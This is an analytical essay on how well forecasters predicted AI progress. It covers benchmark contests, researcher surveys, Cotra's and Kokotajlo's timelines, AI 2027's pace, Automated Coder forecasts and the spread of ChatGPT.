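The results for MATH and MMLU were both outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. On MATH, the forecasters had expected scores of 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, but the field reached about the 2025 level less than a year after they made their forecasts. When Steinhardt first saw these forecasts, he thought even they predicted surprisingly fast progress, since the best score in 2021 was 6.9%. In *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (Steinhardt, 2022), he described the result to other researchers as progress "much faster than predicted".

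One excuse is that the forecasters had little reason to try hard. The prize money was $5,000 per benchmark across all four years, or about $20 per question for each of the 60 to 70 participants. Hypermind also limited how wide a distribution they could enter. But Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a very good record, about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score in 2026. Samotsvety could enter any distribution and gave only about a one in four chance that the score would be above 50% even by then.

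The size of the error also depended on the closing date, and a single date is a crude way to judge a forecast when progress comes in large jumps. The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google language model with further training on mathematical text, which Google happened to announce on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. If Google had announced it a day later, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too optimistic.

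For the second year, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts. He and his group spent one meeting listing possible improvements, and he published his reasoning in July 2022 as *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*. By June 2023, the best score on MATH was 69.6%, from a version of GPT-4 with further mathematical training, and the best score on MMLU was 86.4%, from GPT-4 itself. The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast distribution and the MMLU result was at the 66th, so both were well within the range he expected.

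In his 2023 review, *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt ranked Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, about level with himself or slightly ahead. Next came the AI experts in a 2022 tournament organised by Karger and colleagues, then the superforecasters in that tournament, and last the Hypermind forecasters, who again missed the MMLU score by a wide margin. The tournament had asked about 2024, not 2023, so Steinhardt ranked its participants provisionally by comparing their forecasts with what Metaculus expected in 2023.

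The superforecasters did badly on MATH because they had not heard about Minerva. In the tournament's first round, their 95th-percentile forecast for the 2024 score was 55%, when Minerva had already scored 50% or was about to. By contrast, one participant in both contests said he skipped the tournament's MMLU question because he had learned GPT-4's score months before the public.

After the first year, Steinhardt thought that experts were even worse than the hired forecasters. He came to suspect that he had been comparing different things, because his impression of experts came from casual hallway conversations, while the later forecasts were numbers that people had written down, sometimes for money. Experts willing to register a forecast may also be better at forecasting than other experts.

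The original forecasters also underestimated later progress. They had expected 52% on MATH by June 2025, but by 2025 the best models scored over 97% on a 500-problem subset.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

By 2025, forecasters were mostly interested in agents. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, published in February 2025, predicted benchmark scores for the start of 2026 in two steps. It extrapolated how highly people would rate the best chatbots when comparing their answers, then used data from past models to convert that rating into a benchmark score. The researchers chose this approach after testing six methods on 38 existing models.

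The paper used three benchmarks that require many steps and economically valuable skills. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems, and Cybench of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine learning problems, scored so that 0 matches the starting code's performance and 1 matches a human expert's. The paper forecast that agents with only a basic setup would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified and 55% on Cybench, and that the best agents would score 87% and 66%.

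At about the same time, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast scores at the end of 2025, and 421 people took part. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results, which also serve to check the February extrapolation:

| Benchmark | February extrapolation | Median of the 421 | Score at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
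| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | – | 40% | 40.7% |

The extrapolation overestimated some scores and underestimated others. Its most serious mistake was on RE-Bench, where it expected agents to stay below the human standard. They passed it, at least on the five of seven tasks that the final score covers. The paper had warned that its forecasts might be too low because they left out gains from spending more computation on each answer. Much of the progress in 2025 came from this extra computation.

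The 421 readers did better overall, and very well on FrontierMath and RE-Bench, though their explanations suggest they were partly lucky. A few predicted RE-Bench scores above 1.82, roughly the highest possible score. On Cybench, many thought companies would avoid reporting high scores because these would imply their models were dangerous. On SWE-bench Verified, some started from 55%, which the survey first gave as the best score, although OpenAI's o3 had already reached 71.7%. The median forecast was still too high.

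These forecasters were far from typical. Most had some experience with AI, but usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Those who expected this by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later, so such views may not explain why the group did not underestimate progress as badly as others did.

### The LEAP panel

LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel of the Forecasting Research Institute, regularly puts the same questions to AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, joined in August 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, went through his forecasts in October 2026. Three of them concern capability:

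| Measure | Panel, for end of 2026 | Todd, for end of 2026 | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Mostly below Todd | 32% | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems | Well below Todd on average | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours for most | 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of expert-level problems whose answers a program can check. Todd had expected AI to reach 97% on it in 2030, but AI scored 94% in September 2026, more than three years earlier. His forecast of a 6-hour time horizon, with a range of about 5 to 9 hours, still looked about right in October.

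Todd was even further off on research mathematics. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem or something like it by December 2027, and in September 2026 it helped solve one, the Navier–Stokes problem. That gives him a Brier score of 0.86, against 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 were more cautious still, with a median forecast of about 2054. According to Todd, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few people to predict the result, in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

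### Who came closest

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated recent progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. He suggests that if a chief executive says something will happen within six months, people should expect it in six to 18 months.

Steinhardt had also ranked experts above superforecasters in 2023, using different people and different benchmarks, so this difference is probably real. One explanation is that superforecasters usually ask how often similar things have happened before and adjust from there. That works well for elections and wars, but there were few earlier cases of a MATH score rising from 7% to 50% at once. Experts are more likely to know which improvements other researchers are about to publish. However, the experts in the 2022 tournament gave narrower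 intervals than the superforecasters, and Steinhardt thought the experts might have been overconfident about extreme outcomes.

How accurate company leaders' forecasts look depends on how strictly they are graded. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed five well-known predictions as settled by August 2026 and counted only one as right, that AI would reach the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses included predictions that AI would write 90% of code (Anthropic's Dario Amodei), that agents would join the workforce (Sam Altman) and that AI would be smarter than any human (Elon Musk), all by or during 2025. The Ledger counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, whereas Todd's rule treats a delay of up to a year as normal. A one-year delay may matter a lot to someone deciding when to retrain or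 hire, but a forecast that places an event ten years too late matters more.

### Why most forecasts were too low

Todd blames his own errors on two mistakes. One was reading a logarithmic trend as linear. He had not fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, and much bigger than going from 10% to 12%.

The S-shaped formula that Epoch AI uses to combine benchmarks shows why. Under that formula, steady growth in ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer, meaning right answers divided by wrong ones, by the same factor each year. Here is a made-up benchmark that starts at 2%, with the odds doubling every year, compared with what somebody would expect who simply added two points a year:

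| Year | Odds double every year | Two points added every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 8% | 6% |
| 3 | 14% | 8% |
| 4 | 25% | 10% |
| 5 | 40% | 12% |
| 6 | 57% | 14% |

The two forecasts are indistinguishable after one year. After six years, the forecast that adds the same number of points each year is 43 points too low, although the underlying progress has not sped up. The error shrinks again near the maximum score, where an S-curve flattens and a straight-line forecast can be too high.

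This can't be the whole explanation, however, because Steinhardt's forecasters didn't make that mistake. They expected scores on MATH to rise from 6.9% to 12.7%, 21%, 31% and 52% in successive years, which means the odds of a correct answer would roughly double each year. The odds actually grew almost fourteenfold in the first year. The forecasters got the shape of the curve about right, but their forecast was much too slow because Google improved the training and the way the model worked through a problem, as well as using more compute.

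Todd's other mistake was to expect the pace to return to normal. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. METR's doubling times show how much this lowered his forecasts. A model with a time horizon of one hour would reach 3.6 hours after a year on the long-run trend, but 17 hours at the rate since 2024. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 8 hours, less than half of what the faster trend implies.

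This compromise was reasonable at the time, because only a few models were on the faster trend, tests for an acceleration often give false alarms, and extraordinary runs often end. But it turned out to be wrong, and Todd says he should also have given more weight to the possibility that progress would speed up again. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and found his forecasts more accurate afterwards.

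Steinhardt's review of his own reasoning suggests another cause. He had listed several improvements that might raise the MATH score and expected only some of them to happen, but most did. He also forgot that larger models would also be trained on more text, even though the Chinchilla paper had come out four months before his forecast. A forecaster can easily find a reason to doubt each improvement separately, and doing this several times makes the forecast too low. But when companies compete, only one of them has to make an improvement for the best score to rise.

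### Whether reviews pick out the failures

Published reviews might give a distorted picture, because a large miss makes a better article than a forecast that was off by two points. Todd's headline is about underestimation and his examples from mathematics are memorable, but he is fairly open about the other results. Of the five LEAP forecasts he scores, three were within his intervals and two, on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, were not. He expects that one of the three, the revenue forecast, may turn out too high.

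The best protection against this is to fix the questions in advance and report every answer. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, commissioned 111 AI questions from Metaculus in 2019, and its 2023 review covers all 69 that had a clear answer by then. The review mentions a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak signs that forecasters had expected more progress than occurred. Todd found the opposite. Both findings can be right, because many of the 64 questions closed before GPT-3 had much effect on the field, and not all of them were about language models.

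Steinhardt's first contest and the AI Digest survey also fixed their questions beforehand. Together they include nine benchmark forecasts that are easy to check, four for June 2022 and five for December 2025. Seven were too low and two were too high. If forecasters were equally likely to miss in either direction, at least seven of nine independent forecasts would be too low about 9% of the time. The scores are related, so these nine forecasts provide less evidence than nine independent ones would.

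The sizes of the errors are much stronger evidence than the number of forecasts that were too high or too low. The two forecasts that were too high missed by 4 and 7 points. Among the forecasts that were too low, the one for OSWorld missed by 13 points, the one for Cybench by 20 and the one for MATH by 38.

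## How surveys, scenarios and timelines were revised

Benchmark forecasts can be checked on a set date, but most forecasts of when AI will do all of a person's work can't be checked yet because the predicted dates are still in the future. For now, one can only examine how forecasters have revised these forecasts and whether they had good reasons to.

A good forecast shouldn't move in a direction the forecaster could have foreseen. Someone who predicts 2050 today but is fairly sure they will predict 2045 next year should already be predicting a date closer to 2045. One move to an earlier date may be a sensible response to surprising news, but several in a row suggest that the forecaster keeps reacting too slowly.

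### What AI researchers expected

The best-known survey of AI researchers is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts (2024), a research group in Berkeley, lists rounds in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The organisers wrote to people who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked some when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to take over every occupation. The last two columns show the date by which the combined answers give each outcome a 50% chance.

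| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | late 2130s |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), who ran the 2023 survey, report that the forecast date for AI to do every task became 13 years earlier in one year. Over the previous six years, when GPT-2 and GPT-3 came out, that date had changed by only one year, while the date for every occupation had become about 25 years later. The 2022 survey closed a few months before ChatGPT was released.

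Many researchers seem to have changed their minds when they could use the models rather than when the evidence appeared. GPT-3 and the scaling laws had been public for two years by the summer of 2022. GPT-4 added new evidence in March 2023, so part of the 13-year change may be a reasonable reaction to that. Some may also come from asking different people, since the 2023 survey went to authors from more conferences. The survey didn't ask respondents for a model of progress, so nobody can say how much each factor contributed.

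In 2023 the answers in the last two columns were 69 years apart, which is the survey's biggest puzzle. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so if machines did every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to take over every occupation at about the same time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats the gap as a framing effect, in which the wording of a question changes the answer. The people who got the occupation question had first considered several particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated, which may have made full automation seem further away. Researchers also give later dates when asked how likely something is by a certain year than when asked for the year in which it becomes 50% likely.

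The figure of 2047 comes from combining the respondents' answers. Each respondent gave three points, such as the years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The organisers fitted a curve to each person's points, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%. Other ways of fitting and averaging give different years, and AI Impacts published a separate report by Tom Adamczewski on how to analyse the answers.

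The response rate was 15%, so if people who think a lot about advanced AI are more willing to fill in a long questionnaire about it, the result will lean towards their views. AI researchers as a whole may also be biased, because someone who expected little from the field would probably have chosen another one. A constant bias would affect the dates in the table much more than the changes between them.

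The survey also asked about narrower milestones, some of which AI has since passed. In 2016, the researchers' median forecast was 2026 for writing a high-school history essay that would get a high grade, and 2049 for writing a bestselling book. GPT models could write the essay by 2023, so the first forecast was about three years too late. Scoring the whole list is harder. Scott Alexander tried to score 32 milestones in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* and called the process subjective, because it's often unclear when AI first achieved something like translating as well as a fluent amateur.

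### Cotra's compute model and Metaculus

In her 2020 compute-based report, Ajeya Cotra gave a median date of about 2050 for "transformative AI", which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) brought her median forward to about 2040. She raised her probability by 2036 from 15% to 35%, and gave a 15% probability by 2030.

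Two of Cotra's main reasons for an earlier date concerned the inputs to her forecasting model. She had a lower bar for transformative AI in mind, which brings the date forward even if nothing has changed in the world. She had also become more hopeful that training on short tasks would be enough. Training takes little compute if an AI gets feedback immediately, as it does when predicting a word, but a great deal if it must work for days before getting any. Her third reason, that progress had been surprisingly fast, was more of an impression. She also listed reasons for later dates, such as regulation and the huge investments required.

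Her new date was her own judgement, informed by the model. A table by Epoch AI gives 2052 for the compute model and 2040 for Cotra herself. It also gives 2039 for Metaculus and 2059 for the 2022 researcher survey, a figure from an earlier analysis than the 2060 above. Metaculus users and AI researchers could read the same papers, yet their medians were 20 years apart. The Metaculus forecast was also extremely uncertain, with an 80% interval from 2025 to 2193. By the end of 2024, its median had come forward to about 2031. Metaculus users don't have to give a reason when they change a forecast, so this change can't be traced to a model.

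In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the best model's 50% time horizon on METR's tasks would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% interval of about 15 to 40 hours. She made another big revision a few weeks later, after METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours. Her new guess for December was over 100 hours.

She had started from a horizon of about 5 hours and assumed two doublings a year, which gives 20 hours, then added a little because progress might have sped up. In 2025 alone, however, the horizon had doubled every 3.5 months. That pace would have given 54 hours, and the figures were available in January. She concluded that she should have based her forecast for the next year on the trend of the past year instead of the past seven.

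### "What 2026 looks like"

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, published his first scenario, *What 2026 looks like*, in August 2021. He wrote the most plausible 2022 he could think of, took it as given, then did the same for 2023 and each later year. This forced him to answer questions he would otherwise have skipped, such as what companies would do with a model once they had trained it. He took his forecast of training costs from Cotra's report but assumed a somewhat faster decline, which gave a hundredfold drop by 2025. He expected reality to diverge from the story quickly.

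| Year | What the scenario depicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Chatbots that are fun to talk to but erratic | ChatGPT came out in November |
| 2023 | Enormous hype, and revenue that recovers training costs within about a year | Largely right |
| 2024 | No substantially bigger models, fading hype, an easing chip shortage | Some bigger models, and a worse shortage |
| 2025 | Companies care more about running models for longer than about size; AI plays the board game Diplomacy as well as experts | Right about longer running; a Diplomacy AI had come in 2022 |
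| 2026 | AI assistants finally work for serious tasks | Right |

In 2025, *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 predictions taken from the first three years of the story. The printed totals are 19 right, 8 partly right or ambiguous and 6 wrong, which makes only 33. Adding up the grades for each year gives the missing two:

| Grade | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
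| Right | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Partly right or ambiguous | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| All predictions | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

The share of correct predictions fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as expected when each year's predictions build on the previous year's. With two points for a correct prediction and one for a partly correct one, the grades average 1.34, slightly below the published 1.43. Neither mistake changes the overall conclusion that more than half of a detailed story came true, even though it was published more than a year before ChatGPT.

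One person did the grading in about an hour, mostly by intuition, and some of the marks are debatable. The grader listed the prediction of no substantially bigger models in 2024 among the most impressive, but in a 2026 interview with Kokotajlo about the scenario, Clara Collier counted it as a miss, and he agreed. The grader also had to turn phrases into predictions, including "the hype is building", which would have been hard to get wrong.

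In the interview *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), Kokotajlo said he had got the technology mostly right by asking what the obvious next step would be. A model that predicts text can become a chatbot, and a chatbot can write notes to itself before answering, search the web and check another model's work. He admitted to some luck with the exact years. He had expected agents to learn by training on games, but developers used mathematics, coding and web research instead. He had also overestimated how quickly companies would build chip factories, and he "basically missed" on propaganda, which he had expected to fill the internet.

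Kokotajlo disputes that he expects everything to happen too soon. He pointed out that, if anything, he had underestimated how many people would use chatbots. The person who graded the predictions in 2025 also found them too cautious about what models could do, and more accurate about technology than about society.

### AI 2027 and its pace

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) used the same method with far more numbers. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own programming early in 2027 and uses the resulting AI for AI research. By the end of the year, the company has superintelligence, AI that is far better than people at everything. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the company slows down and one in which it races on.

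Many readers took 2027 as the writers' median. In a note added in November 2025, the writers explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The median often falls after the most likely year when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. If someone gives 2027 a 20% chance, every other year a smaller chance, and the 2040s and beyond a fair chance, the median can easily fall in the 2030s.

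Because the scenario has so many dated numbers, its writers could compare its pace with that of real events. The scenario had OpenAI's valuation rising from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in June, but the company did not reach that valuation until October. The rise took about six months instead of two, or about one third of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) made such comparisons in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, and concluded that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

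The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo first grouped the predictions by type, which gave 58% to 66%. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they thought this was a worse measure.

The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. The scenario predicted that the best score on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. METR's time horizons were either on schedule or at two thirds of the predicted pace, depending on which version of the prediction is used, because the graph published with the scenario contained an error and did not match the writers' own model.

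The weakest result was for the quantity that matters most to the story, how much AI speeds up AI research. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that this speedup was, by the writers' own estimate, at only 17% of the predicted level, and argued that the 65% mainly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The criticism is fair because OpenBrain's takeoff in 2027 depends on AI research speeding up, and a valuation on schedule wouldn't make up for a shortfall there. A reply defended the score by citing the revenue of leading AI companies, which had since passed the scenario's forecast.

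In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the estimate to about 75% after a preliminary look at newer data. By August, the range was 70% to 90%. The August range isn't fully comparable with the earlier estimates because Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which had included the slow SWE-bench result, and some compute predictions for late 2025. Dropping expired predictions is reasonable, but it may account for some of the apparent acceleration. They also found that the story's mid-2026 chapter had held up less well than the one before it. In the story, China has merged its AI projects into one national effort by then, but there was no sign of that.

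### Dates for automated coding

The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, also publishes dates separately from the scenario. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder. An AI company has one when it would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. These are the medians of two of the group's forecasters:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons for the change |
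|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 | A new model, and slower progress than in the scenario |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons, and Claude Opus 4.6 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New estimates from coding speed-up and revenue |

The January dates were later than the group's forecasts at the time of AI 2027. Lifland's median in April 2025 had been 2030, for a slightly more demanding milestone, and the model behind the scenario had given December 2028. According to eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*, Kokotajlo said that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario, and the group now put superintelligence nearer to 2034. The group had also lowered its estimate of how much AI had been speeding up research in early 2025, and in its new model it assumed a smaller speed-up before coding is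 fully automated. The dates therefore moved mostly because of modelling. By August, Lifland had returned to about his original date.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explained the April move in unusual detail. Because METR had revised its test and new models had kept to the faster trend, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of how long the time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Such a revision is easy to defend because anyone can put the new figures into the model and get the new date.

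Kokotajlo's other change relied much more on impression. The forecasting model treats coding as automated once AI reaches a set time horizon, and he lowered that threshold from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, cutting the threshold to a third removes 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months. The forecast moved by about a year and a half in total, so roughly a third of the shift may have come from his opinion of Opus 4.6, though the exact share depends on the rest of the calculation.

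The group itself was unhappy with the time horizon, because nobody knows which horizon would amount to an Automated Coder. In August it preferred a method based on how many times faster AI makes programmers. If *u* is that speed-up today, *U* is the speed-up an Automated Coder would give, and the amount above 1 doubles every *d* months, then

months to go = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo chose *u* = 2, *U* = 20 and *d* = 5. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, from August 2026 to May 2028. In his full model, progress can also accelerate as AI takes over more of the research, which is one reason his overall median is half a year earlier.

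The formula is simple, but nobody has a good measurement to put into it:

| Today's speed-up | Doubling time | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 4×, from Anthropic's employee survey | 3.5 months | about May 2027 |
| 2×, Kokotajlo's estimate | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2×, the top of the range in a METR study | 5 months | about May 2029 |

Employees may overestimate how much AI helps them. METR thinks its own figure is too low, because people who expected AI to help a lot were less willing to take part in the study. Kokotajlo's value lies between the employees' estimates and METR's figure. He chose the doubling time partly by deferring to his colleagues' instincts.

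A third method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date, and became somewhat more confident. His confidence seems to have risen more than the agreement justifies, because he chose the inputs to all three. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concedes that the forecasters may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views, although they tried to choose them before looking at the results.

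The forecasters gave wide ranges around their medians. Kokotajlo's 80% interval in August ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. Lifland adds time to his forecast to allow for unnoticed mistakes in the model. He did the same in 2025 and thinks it improved his forecast.

### November 2026

In November, the group abandoned its August dates after less than three months because of METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. A company reaches this milestone, which is harder than the Automated Coder, when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo had put the chance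 of reaching it before 2029 at only 50%.

The forecast depends on METR's central estimate that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. That share of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a reconstruction of AI 2027 in which the pace reaches that level only around April 2027. By that measure, real progress is five months ahead of the scenario, although in August the group had still thought it was behind.

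METR's two figures are not equally well supported. Anthropic allowed METR to publish the curve behind the 1.9, but removed most of the evidence behind the conclusions about AI's role. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that even the 1.9 ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. With 1.4 and the same 80%, AI's contribution would raise the pace to only 1.3 times the old level.

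The group's forecasting model had not expected a figure like 1.7. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, it gave such a speed-up by November a chance of less than 4%. The forecasters kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure, and compared the result with simpler methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's model, keeping only the matching simulations | February 2027 |
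| AI's research judgement keeps improving at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's share of automated research tasks keeps growing | late 2027 |
| The speed-up reported by Anthropic's staff keeps growing | mid-2028 |

The first date deserves the least trust. When something happens that was very unlikely under a model, the model may be wrong. Suppose a forecaster was 90% sure of the model, which gave the speed-up a 4% chance, and put the chance at 40% if the model was wrong. After seeing the speed-up, the forecaster should be only 47% sure of the model. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error but reached no firm conclusion. The simpler methods don't have this problem, and most still point to 2027.

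Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated how much more research work it would take for models to improve twice as fast. Models improve through more training compute and better methods. If each had contributed half of the old pace and compute grows no faster than before, methods must now improve three times as fast, since 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. Improving methods takes researchers' work and compute for experiments. In her simple model, research output grows with the square root of each, so tripling it through work alone requires nine times as much work. She gives a range of four to nine times, then raises it to about ten because the easy ideas are found first.

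Anthropic's employees informally report about twelve times, which fits well. But the result depends heavily on the assumption that output grows with the square root of work. If output grew with work to the power of 0.7, tripling it would take less than five times as much work. In August, Kokotajlo had estimated that AI made coding alone twice as fast, though one would expect AI to help more with coding than with research as a whole. Some of that difference must come from how people estimate the speed-up, because AI can hardly have improved that much in three months.

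The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz moved in the same direction but not as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if none existed by the end of 2028. He thinks many of the November revisions were months overdue, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their internal pace, and he asks what people had expected METR to find.

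## How quickly people and firms took up text generators

An AI company could use a Superhuman AI Researcher for months before releasing it to the public as a product. How fast a product spreads depends on much more than the ability of its model.

### Between a capable model and wide use

In 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through an interface for programmers, and it kept a waiting list until November 2021. The original GPT-3 only continued text, so a user who wanted an answer had to write a passage that the answer would naturally follow. Users also paid by the token, which discouraged casual use.

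How reliable a model must be to save time depends on how long its output takes to check. Suppose an employee needs 30 minutes to write a report and 5 minutes to check a model's draft, and has to start from scratch if the draft is bad. If the model fails with probability f, using it takes 5 + 30f minutes on average, so it saves time if it fails less than 83% of the time. If checking takes 25 minutes because the employee has to look up every figure, the model must fail less than 17% of the time. Programmers can check code quickly by running tests, which helps explain why customers started paying for coding agents early.

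A firm also has to fit the model into its existing work. Someone must give it access to files, decide what it may do without asking, and take responsibility for its mistakes. Anthropic has warned that it remains unclear when an agent's actions legally bind the organisation using it, and that human reviewers may be unable to keep pace (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). OpenAI has begun to sell agents for particular jobs, such as accounting and marketing, which a firm can set up centrally, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

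### Why ChatGPT spread when GPT-3 had not

GPT-3 remained a niche product for more than two years. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's 2022 revenue at $28 million, including the first month of ChatGPT. In 2023, OpenAI's revenue reached a rate of $1 billion a year.

The model had changed much less than the revenue. Developers had been able to use InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions, since January 2022, but there was no comparable rush to use it. On 30 November 2022, OpenAI put a somewhat better model of this kind on a free web page, where anyone could type a question and then a follow-up. Access, ease of use and price all improved that day, so nobody can say how much each contributed. But the lack of a rush while InstructGPT was available only to developers is good evidence that a better model alone was not enough.

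In 2022, Gwern wrongly predicted that the largest companies would be "too terrified of PR" to let people use their models directly. He expected them to use the models out of sight, for example to rank search results, while start-ups produced the striking applications. This was a fair description of the large companies at the time, since Google had announced PaLM that spring without releasing it. He later called ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment" that panicked them into dropping their caution. He doesn't feel bad about the mistake because, he writes, nobody inside or outside OpenAI had realised how popular a better InstructGPT with a convenient web page would be. He adds that ordinary people don't know in advance what will convince them, and that it might have taken GPT-4 to do so.

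That is a good excuse for missing the date but a weaker one for the prediction itself, which assumed that the large companies' fear of embarrassment would not change. A smaller company has less of a reputation to lose, and once it has shown how many people want a chatbot, a large company that holds back can lose customers. Gwern partly anticipated this when he expected the striking applications to come from start-ups. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, by contrast, had included popular chatbots.

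### A billion weekly users

OpenAI has reported its weekly users since 2023, so this is the easiest measure to follow over time:

| Date | Weekly users |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million |
| October 2025 | over 800 million |
| February 2026 | over 900 million |
| September 2026 | 1.2 billion |

Sam Altman announced the first two figures at OpenAI's annual developer events. The February figure comes from DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news brief, and the September figure from OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). The September figure covers all of OpenAI's products, while the earlier ones cover only ChatGPT, but this makes little difference because ChatGPT alone had passed 1.2 billion by then.

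Over the first 23 months in the table, the number of users roughly tripled each year, but over the next 12 it grew only by half. Extrapolating the earlier rate in October 2025 would have given a forecast of about 2.4 billion users a year later, twice the actual number. The number of weekly users rose by about 30 million a month in both periods. Forecasters who read exponential curves as straight lines underestimated progress, but an exponential forecast would have overestimated the number of users, which can't exceed the number of people online.

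Even so, ChatGPT spread much faster than the internet. It went from 100 million weekly users to a billion in less than three years, while the internet took about eight, from roughly 1997 to 2005. Smartphones took about five years to reach a billion in use after the first iPhone came out in 2007. The comparison favors ChatGPT, though, because the internet and smartphones could spread only as people bought devices and companies laid cables and built masts. ChatGPT was free to try and used equipment that was already in place.

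Someone counted as a weekly user may ask only one question a week. Over 100 million ChatGPT users, or about one in twelve, paid for it in December 2026, according to DoNews. In February, it had just over 50 million individual subscribers and 9 million paying business users, so the number of paying users is growing much faster than the total number of users.

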